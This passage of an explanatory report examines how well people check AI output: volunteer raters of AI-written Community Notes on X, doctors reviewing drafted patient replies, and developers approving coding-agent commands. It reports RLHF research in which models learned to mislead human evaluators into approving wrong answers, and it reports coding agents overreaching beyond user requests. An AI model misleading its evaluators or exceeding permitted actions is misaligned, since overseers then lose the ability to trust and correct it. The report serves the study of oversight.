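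Raters never approved the note, but people who saw screenshots of the draft accused MSNBC of manipulation. Sofia Rubinson, a NewsGuard editor who covered the story, told CJR that she could not remember another case in which a screenshot of a note still being rated spread a false claim. The AI writer later acknowledged the mistake, with a screenshot of the note.

X's rule worked as designed, since the note never appeared publicly under the post. But the rule controls only what appears there. A screenshot of a draft looks a lot like a real correction, and most people who see it won't know that notes need approval. AI writers increase the number of these drafts, most of which never reach Helpful status. Deleting a bad draft quickly leaves less time for anyone to copy it, but doesn't remove copies already made.

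CJR found other mistakes in proposed AI notes. One note said a September 2025 incident took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and another called him a private citizen, although he was in his second term. Raters voted against both. Anyone who follows the news could spot these errors without opening a link, so the votes show only that raters catch obvious falsehoods.

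A false AI note that raters approved would matter more. CJR, the R Street Institute, and Miller and colleagues describe none, but that is weak evidence that none exist. A false note goes on display because its raters missed the error, and it becomes a news story only if somebody else notices. Rubinson said that NewsGuard had seen inaccurate Community Notes before, and the experts in Wu and colleagues' study found 89 approved notes that misrepresented their sources, though people wrote those notes. Thousands of AI notes go on display every month, and it would be surprising if none were false.

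### Accurate notes that stay hidden

Raters can also fail as a check by keeping true notes from being shown. This matters because Miller and colleagues cite research that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appears.

In the Los Angeles ballot case mentioned earlier, an influencer took screenshots of the Associated Press website while it was updating its vote counts and presented the changing numbers as proof of fraud. Elon Musk, X's owner, helped spread the claim. Fact-checkers answered it quickly, but no note appeared. DiResta concludes that on a subject this partisan, even an accurate and neutrally worded correction may not be approved.

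*The trust consensus paradox*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, also reports more broadly that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often stayed unpublished. In a Poynter (2025) article on research by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, the journalism scholar Lucas Graves says the program's structure keeps many notes that cite professional fact-checks from becoming visible.

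In October 2026, NewsGuard counted how many X posts making false claims about the US midterm elections had a note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 93.1% had none and only 13 did, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. One post claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Musk had spread at least four of the false claims, and none of his posts spreading them had a note.

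NewsGuard counted missing notes, and raters may not be to blame for all of them. Some posts may never have had a note proposed. On others, a good note may have drawn too few ratings, or drawn plenty but failed to win support across the political divide. Only the last of these is a failure of raters' judgment. We would learn much more about the rating step if NewsGuard also counted the accurate notes proposed on the same posts.

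Data on all notes suggest that notes stay undecided both because they get too few ratings and because raters disagree. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes in Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings, so they had almost no chance of being shown, whatever their raters thought. The R Street Institute looked only at AI notes, for an earlier period, and classed a smaller share as short of ratings, 7,040 of 22,499 undecided notes. This implies that X's filter against one-sided support had stopped the rest, more than two thirds. The institute estimates that about 6,200 of the notes short of ratings would reach Helpful status if enough people rated them. This estimate assumes that they are as good as the notes that did get a verdict, which nobody has checked.

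Some true notes should stay hidden because the post doesn't need them. The R Street Institute describes a rejected AI note that correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Wu and colleagues found that 44.3% of rejected health notes passed both source tests. These probably include many notes like that one, along with some corrections that readers could have used. An auditor would have to record separately whether each hidden note was true and whether the post needed it. NewsGuard's posts all contained a false claim about an election, so it is hard to dispute that they needed notes.

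Maldita recommends that platforms require less agreement before they display a note, to give more weight to factual accuracy. That would release some of the accurate election notes, but also false notes that only one side likes. How many false notes it released would depend on how accurate the undecided notes are. Most notes are undecided, and Wu and colleagues did not sample them.

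## Experiments on how people check fluent machine-written text

Audits and rating records cover only what happens after a rater has decided. In experiments, researchers choose which texts are false, randomly assign who sees them and count how many people accept them, so they can directly measure how well people tell accurate text from false text. Most experiments so far tested chatbot answers on paid participants, so their results may not fully apply to volunteers rating notes on X.

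### Wrong answers with good explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each to judge as true or false. The claims were hard because other people had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Participants with no help got 59% right, those who read a short ChatGPT explanation got 74%, and those who read ten Wikipedia passages got 73%. The group with passages took two and a half minutes per claim, while the group with explanations took one minute.

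On the 22% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanations judged only 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people with no help and 54% for people with the passages. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones did not seem odd to them.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a larger test with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but of the 20 true ones it called four false and was unsure about 13. Its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans widened the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT called a true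 headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points.

Both studies used GPT-3.5, which made far more mistakes than current models do. Better models give people fewer wrong answers, but people may still follow the ones that remain.

A later experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), tested which parts of an answer persuade people. 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta when it was right and when it was wrong. The last column gives the difference, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

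| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first two differences are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Links alone made people somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last row is the closest to an AI-drafted note, which has both an explanation and a link. In that condition, participants accepted 80% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones.

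Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants still agreed with these explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. Some participants evidently read closely, but most missed an error they could have found without looking anything up.

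People did much better in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 208 participants eight claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. It made no significant difference whether the AI justified its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no reasons.

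The two experiments differ in more than the evidence. Asking for more research is an easier way to avoid accepting a machine's answer than committing to the opposite one, and Theta's questions were unusually misleading. Raters on X can similarly avoid a judgment by leaving a note unrated. But the contrast suggests that the share of people who fall for fluent errors isn't fixed and depends heavily on what the interface makes easy.

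### How often people open the sources

Participants in the Theta experiment clicked at least one link in roughly a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that 303 people who put their own questions to a chatbot checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them. Checking meant resting the mouse on a citation number to see the web address, so participants probably read the cited pages even less often.

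In a small study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with about 22% hovered over and 12% clicked. Satisfaction mostly stayed above four out of five, even for chatbots with poor references.

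In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. They could read the evidence without leaving the task, whereas a link sends people to another site. Only 55% to 57% opened every document when the AI gave an explanation, compared with 83% when it didn't. Notes on X have both features that discourage checking, an explanation and evidence behind a link.

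Opening a source doesn't guarantee that people use it well. Theta's links all led to real and mostly accurate pages, but when Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a link got the question right only 37% of the time. Those who had links and ignored them got it right 24% of the time, though some of this difference may be because people who click are more careful in general.

In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some asked the same chatbot that had given them the information, which is not an independent check. Participants also agreed more often with a warm chatbot than with a less friendly one, specifically when the chatbot was wrong.

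Links raise trust even when nobody opens them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. References made people trust the answers more and want to share them more, by the same amount whether the references were valid, broken or invented. Ding and colleagues also found that citations raised trust, although random ones raised it less than relevant ones. Their participants had asked the questions themselves and could see the links' addresses by hovering over them, which may have made the mismatches easier to notice. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, and extra links likewise did not help the AI notes in Li and Bakker's data.

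*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six chatbots on questions about the news and finds no clear relationship between how often they cite sources and how accurate they are. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right in 93.7%. With only six chatbots, the comparison could reliably detect only a very strong link. Even so, a citation alone seems a poor reason to trust a machine's answer.

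Professional duty doesn't seem to be enough to make people check carefully. In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not thoroughly check the references in papers they review.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 5,151 people saw a chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without some sign of its sources or its confidence. These signs had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people found the answer, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. A rater on X usually has to decide before learning whether a note is correct, which is the stage at which the signs had an effect. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever signs they carried.

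One person the same team interviewed believed that an AI that reported high confidence had already double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. Raters may assume the same of a note that reads as if somebody researched it.

### What an "AI-generated" label does

Automation bias would lead people to scrutinise a text less when they know a machine wrote it, but a label saying so could instead make them more cautious. Li and Aral's experiment is the clearest test because both groups read identical text. People who believed that AI had generated it trusted it less and were less willing to share it than people who believed it came from an ordinary search.

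Frequent users of generative AI trusted the AI results more than people who rarely use it, and college graduates trusted them more than people without a degree. Raters who are used to asking Grok about posts may therefore take little notice of X's purple label.

Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, studied a setting closer to Community Notes and found no clear effect of whether people thought feedback came from AI or a human expert. They asked 893 people to write a note on a political post and then revise it in response to feedback. GPT-4 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told about half the participants that a human expert had. Both groups used the feedback to a similar degree. On posts from the other political side, the revised notes matched the feedback slightly more closely when people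 thought it came from AI, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants were taking advice on their own writing, not judging a stranger's note.

A label may make people a little more suspicious, but neither study tested whether it makes them better at finding errors. Li and Aral compared trust in the same answers under two labels and did not compare true answers with false ones. People can also report less trust in a text without checking its links.

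The worked example, in which 10% of raters verify each note, shows what would happen if the label made raters more suspicious but no more likely to check. Suppose the label lowers the chance that a rater approves a plausible note from 85% to 75%. False notes then pass 38% of the time instead of 74%, but true notes pass 62% of the time instead of 93%. If 5% of drafts are false, the share of displayed notes that are false falls only from 4.0% to 3.1%, and the public sees a third fewer true notes.

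Community Notes raters rate AI notes higher than human ones despite the purple label, so whatever they like about the notes outweighs any suspicion the label creates.

### When errors are rare

Raters may also miss errors more often when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. No experiment appears to have tested this effect on AI-written text, but there is reason to expect a similar one that doesn't depend on eyesight or boredom.

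Suppose that reading a note gives a rater some amount of doubt, scored as a number. The score averages 0 for true notes and 1.5 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The rater rejects any note whose score passes a cut-off, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The best cut-off depends on p, the share of notes that are false:

cut-off = 1.5/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/1.5

If half the notes are false, the cut-off for rejecting a note is 0.75, and the rater misses 23% of the false ones. If 5% are false, the cut-off rises to about 2.7, because a lower one would reject too many true notes, and the rater misses 89% of the false ones. The rater is equally able to tell true notes from false ones in both cases. When 5% are false, the rater misjudges 4.8% of all notes, barely better than the 5% error rate of someone who approves everything.

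This rater treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. A rater who thought approving a false note was much worse than rejecting a true one would set a lower cut-off for rejection and catch more false notes. X's Rating Impact score gives raters no reason to do this, because it rewards them for matching a note's eventual status.

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than a good AI writer should be on X. Theta got half its answers wrong, and so did the system that Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested. If 5% of proposed notes were false, participants in those studies saw errors ten times as often as raters would, so the results could make raters look more vigilant than they are. The error rate affects vigilance through what people expect, though, and Theta's participants never learned how often it was wrong. They may have treated it like any chatbot they use at home,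 in which case the high error rate would not have made them more alert.

### Help that shows evidence, verdicts or arguments

If people skip checking because it takes effort, an AI system could do some of the work for them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, is the most thorough test of this. Paid raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. However, people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

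Jain and colleagues then compared nine kinds of help with no help on those hard sentences, using different raters for each. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, clearly raised accuracy. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence got 79.3% of sentences right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, they got 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

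When raters saw everything except the automated fact-checker's confidence score, their accuracy rose to 86% if the fact-checker was right, but they did significantly worse than people with no help if it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so these raters were mostly repeating the fact-checker's verdict.

Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the automated fact-checker decided the sentences where its confidence was high and a majority vote of raters with evidence decided the rest. It was 89.3% when the raters had no evidence and 87.7% when the fact-checker worked alone. X lets only people rate notes, which excludes the fact-checker's part of this arrangement, but X could still show raters quotations.

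The benefit was gone in a later wave of tests, by which time the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped raters, and the full package of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters working alone. Part of the unaided raters' improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool. Still, help that suits new raters could make the experienced raters who supply most of the ratings on X less accurate.

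The evidence shown to people also has to be complete and fairly selected. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people did worse when the search had missed a sentence they needed. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that their quotations came word for word from the page, which prevents invented quotations but still allows selective quotation, one of the errors that experts found in approved health notes. If the program that drafts a note also picks the passage that raters see, its choice of passage can repeat the mistake in the note.

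Adding a verdict back can cancel the benefit of showing people evidence. When Si and colleagues gave people both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation, participants took longer than any other group, 2.7 minutes per claim, but got only 43% right when the explanation was wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. The groups were small, so the gap may not be exact, but nothing suggests that the extra reading protected people from a bad explanation.

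Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, show on a larger scale how AI help can replace people's judgment with the machine's. They had 416 raters judge 3,957 items, such as factual answers and plans that might be unsafe, and took the majority view of three raters on each. In one form of help, the AI model Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In another, Gemini broke the task into steps and filled in those where its confidence was high.

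Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the steps. But on items Sonnet got wrong by itself, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they had its list. On items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7 and 12 points. Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

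When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on a set of tests for AI deception and 16% on a set about values. This happened even though the list hid the model's ranking and put the options in random order, which should have encouraged raters to think. The help with steps left people little to do. On a set of questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the steps.

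This kind of help is worse for a crowd than one would expect from the overall accuracy, because an assistant built on a model like the AI writer's can lead all the raters to make the same mistakes as the writer.

Li and colleagues propose another way to help raters, a debate between two AIs. One would attack a note by checking its sources and looking for evidence against it, the other would defend it, and the rater would decide which was right. Jain and colleagues tried a one-round version in which the fact-checker argued both that a sentence was accurate and that it was not. Raters did no better or worse than they did alone, whether the verdict the fact-checker usually gave was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored the arguments.

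When Si and colleagues showed participants arguments on both sides, their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim. For example, it defended the false claim that a baseball manager ranked third in the all-time rankings by repeating the error. Neither experiment had a critic look for faults in a particular note, so Li and colleagues' version might work better. But it would take longer to read than the note, and hurried raters might skip it.

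Critiques may be more useful before rating begins. In Mohammadi and Yasseri's experiment, feedback that argued against a note led to the largest improvements when writers used it, but they were less likely to use it than supportive feedback. A second group of 1,354 people judged the revised notes for helpfulness, not truth, so some of the improvement may be in the wording.

### Paid participants and volunteers

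People who rate notes on X differ from these participants in ways that could make them better or worse at checking accuracy. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that the two groups like similar notes. An AI model combined existing notes on a post into many possible new ones, and a second model, trained on 2.1 million volunteers' ratings, picked the best. Paid participants, who did not know which note was which, preferred the result to the best existing note 75.2% of the time and found it more helpful than a plain AI summary 61.5% of the time. The volunteers' ratings therefore predicted, at least roughly, what paid participants would like. But a filter for neutral language also affected which note was chosen, and nobody in the experiment judged whether the notes were true.

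Experiment participants and Community Notes volunteers differ more in why they read a text. Participants get whatever question comes next, often one the researchers chose because few people know the answer, and Theta's users were told not to search the web themselves. Volunteers choose which notes to rate, so some already know the airport or vaccine study a note is about, and they can search as much as they like.

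Volunteers also have political loyalties. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite earlier research on Birdwatch in which people tended to rate notes from their own side helpful and notes from the other side unhelpful. Paid participants lack this partisan motive to look for flaws, so the experiments probably overstate how easily a false political note would pass. They are less informative about how many true notes partisans would vote down. They should be a better guide to notes on subjects that nobody feels strongly about, such as old flood footage.

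Payment also affects how people check. Theta's paid participants spent roughly one to one and a half minutes on each question, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes or failed an attention check. A volunteer scrolling through X may spend a few seconds on a dull note. Volunteers could be more careful than paid participants on the notes they care about and less careful on the rest.

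Platforms can recruit raters as well as rely on volunteers. According to *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, inviting random users or hiring people makes organised manipulation much harder than letting anyone flag content, because attackers would need to be invited in large numbers. Recruited raters would also be more like the people in these experiments, including in their reluctance to open links.

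### Planting false notes on purpose

Researchers could avoid the comparison by running a seeded-error test on X's own raters, mixing notes with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch. No published study appears to have done this with Community Notes.

Researchers would start with notes that fact-checkers have confirmed and write a false version of each. For the airport note, the false version could give the wrong year and link to a real news report about a different flood, while keeping the same length, tone and outlet. Each rater would see one version at random, among many ordinary notes. Discrimination would be approval of the true version minus approval of the false one. Because the two versions look alike, raters could only earn a positive score by checking or by knowing the subject.

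Small differences take a lot of ratings to detect. If raters approved 80% of the true notes and 60% of the false ones, about 80 ratings of each kind of note would usually be enough to detect the difference. If they approved 75% of the false ones, it would take about 1,100 of each. Ratings of the same note tend to resemble one another, so the researchers would need to spread the ratings over many pairs of notes.

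The same test could settle several open questions. Hiding the purple label from half the raters would show whether the label makes them more careful. Raising the share of false notes from 5% to 50% for some raters would show whether they miss errors more often when errors are rare. Adding a quoted passage from the source would show whether evidence helps them check real notes.

Researchers can also use seeded errors to estimate how many real errors nobody noticed. Suppose raters catch 12 of 40 planted false notes, or 30%, and also catch 15 false notes that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, those 15 are about 30% of the real total, so the queue held about 50 real false notes and raters missed about 35. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, this method makes raters look better than they are.

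Planting a falsehood on the live platform could do harm, because raters might approve it and X would then show it to the public as a correction. Keeping it off display would not be enough, since screenshots of the unapproved note on the Boston protest spread anyway. The ratings would also enter X's public data and the records AI writers learn from, and raters who followed the majority on a false note would gain or lose points for it. Most raters would be taking part without having agreed to.

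A responsible test would therefore need raters' consent, a technical block on displaying the planted notes, and an explanation afterwards, like the one Theta's participants received. Asking for consent would affect the results, since people who know that some notes are false will look harder. Asking months in advance would reduce this problem but not remove it.

X could instead invite experienced contributors to rate true and false versions of notes on old posts in a private copy of the rating form. The false notes would be unlikely to mislead anyone else, since they would appear only there and be corrected at the end. These raters would probably catch more errors than usual, because some would remember the original posts and none would be rushing to respond to breaking news. If even they approved the false versions nearly as often as the true ones, hurried raters on the live site would probably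 do no better.

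## What the case shows about human oversight of AI

No one appears to have planted false notes in X's rating queue, but researchers have planted errors in AI drafts for doctors and in the requests that coding agents make to their users. In both settings, as in note rating, a system produces more than people can examine, people approve its output because it looks right or because they tested it, and their approvals shape what the system does next.

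Li and colleagues listed overloaded raters among the risks of admitting AI writers. Software developers already report a similar problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which are programs that write code and run commands for a user. Of these developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

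Software tools can learn from approvals too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a proposed system, Hedwig, that uses developers' decisions to learn when an agent should stop and ask for input. After interviewing 18 practitioners and surveying 115, they advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also approve out of fatigue. If a tired developer approves fifty requests without reading them, software that learns from those approvals will ask less often.

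### Doctors and drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician can edit each draft before sending it. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this review step with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites. Each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors.

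Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged that error. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. One doctor caught all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

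The study was small and the patients were fictitious. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots behaved differently. They used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. The edits may not reflect closer scrutiny, because clinicians can edit a draft without checking it. The drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies, so some of the edits may have been cuts.

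Checking also uses up the time that drafting saves. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 patient conversations, makes the same point in its title. A doctor who checks every draft as carefully as a new letter saves little time, and skimming saves much more but risks missing errors.

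Training alone doesn't stop people from being misled by AI errors. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

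People can defer to AI even when it doesn't produce fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a single label with no explanatory text. The first ten were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The review found no study that directly tested whether fluent AI text makes clinicians more deferential.

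### Developers and coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that often stopped to ask permission before running a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of these requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

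Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to present human review as weak. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own.

In Anthropic's usage data, real users of its coding tool reject about 3% of permission requests, most of which are presumably harmless. The testers' 5% refusal rate for a dangerous command late in a session is hardly higher, so they seem to have barely distinguished dangerous commands from ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the users and testers are different people.

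The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. A plan is easier to judge because the user can compare it with what they wanted. Similarly, in a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, the most common reason, while only 34% had done so because of a risky command. The most common complaint about AI notes from raters on X is that the post didn't need a note. People seem better at noticing when an AI has done the wrong task than when it has made mistakes in the right one.

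People who check one kind of AI work carefully don't always check other kinds carefully. In the same survey, about half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

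These are self-reports from volunteers who mostly came through social media, and people may misjudge how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that teams merged AI-co-authored changes faster than human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. Those changes may have needed less discussion or may have received less attention. The same two explanations could apply to the smaller number of ratings on AI notes.

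### Where reviewers catch more

Reviewers do much better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people with no software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 people who reviewed every action by hand blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their discrimination, as this report defines it, was about 54 points, although they spent only about eight seconds on each action.

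Radiologists did better still when their job was to find mistakes. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues planted common errors, such as omissions and left-right confusions, in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took 25 seconds per report.

| Who reviewed | What was wrong | Share caught |
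|---|---|---|
| 1,053 testers of a coding agent (Anthropic) | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| 20 primary-care doctors (PC Med Project) | Four of 18 drafted messages | About a third |
| 34 people supervising an assistant (Yan) | Seven of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Radiologists proofreading reports (Gertz and colleagues) | Errors planted in 200 reports | 80–89% |

The rows differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but two differences stand out. Yan's participants saw the task and a plain description of each action on the screen, so they could spot overreach without looking anything up. The radiologists knew they were looking for errors, while the testers and doctors were trying to get their work done. A rater on X is usually closer to the testers and doctors, since X asks raters whether a note is helpful and the evidence is on another site.

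Reviewers also do well when they independently know the right answer. *For the Record*, a review of speech technology in medicine, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician can compare the note with their memory of the appointment. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis were also omissions, in drafts that otherwise read well.

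Yan's study also included people who set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action by hand. People had explicitly approved most of the overreach that went through. Participants in all groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that someone is exercising control.

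### Training on approval

Approval matters even more when developers use it to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If the scorers miss some mistakes, training can reward mistakes of that kind.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models for question answering and programming on an imperfect signal of human approval. The models got better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers and programs were correct. For comparison, the researchers then rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and wrongly approved answers increased much less.

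The models trained on correctness generally gave unconvincing explanations of their answers to questions, so evaluators often said they were unsure. But on programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

The experiment is two years old and covers two tasks with models of its time, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in current systems. It does establish a mechanism that doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive.

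Nobody appears to have shown the same effect for notes. The conditions for it exist, since CN Grok's training used past ratings. But the Community Writer's own checks could weaken the effect. Partisan raters could weaken it too, because they have a motive to find fault that the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment lacked.

X could test whether training on ratings makes notes more accurate by using the posts where it has already submitted notes from both CN Grok and Grok 4.20. Fact-checkers could judge the accuracy of each pair without knowing which model wrote which note. If raters approved of CN Grok's notes more often but the notes were no more accurate, the training would have taught it mainly to please raters. If the notes were also more accurate, the ratings would have carried some information about truth.

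Li and colleagues propose a training method that would make raters' role less direct. A program would first learn to predict how people with different views would rate a note, and the note writer would then learn to write notes that the program rates highly. The program would probably miss whatever real raters overlook and add errors of its own. Li and colleagues also suggest adapting approved notes to similar posts, which would save volunteers a lot of work but would let the error in one mistakenly approved note spread to many posts.

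### What Community Notes has and what it lacks

Community Notes has many reviewers, unlike a doctor or developer working alone. How much they help depends heavily on how the system treats a lone objection. Suppose each of 11 doctors independently has a one-in-three chance of catching the error in a draft. At least one of them will catch it about 99% of the time, but a majority will catch it only about 12% of the time. A hospital that stopped every draft to which anyone objected would be very safe, but it would also be very slow. X's scorer weighs objections against approvals, so a lone objection can easily be outweighed.

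Mixed viewpoints among reviewers are even rarer outside Community Notes. On X, someone often has an ongoing reason to prove the AI draft wrong, at least when the note is political, but no one on a hospital ward or in a software team does.

A note that nobody rates stays hidden, and raters can skip notes they don't understand. A developer who skips a permission request stops the agent, so the easy way to continue is to approve it. Another advantage of Community Notes is that its rating data are public, whereas only 20% of the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Raters can also take a displayed note down during its first two weeks, although people who saw it earlier may never learn of the change. A doctor can send a second message, but the patient may already have acted on the first.

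Raters lack professional training, and most would face no consequences for approving a false note, whereas a doctor can face a complaint or lose a licence. The studies above suggest that neither training nor responsibility is enough to make people check, but they don't show that reviewers would do equally well without them.

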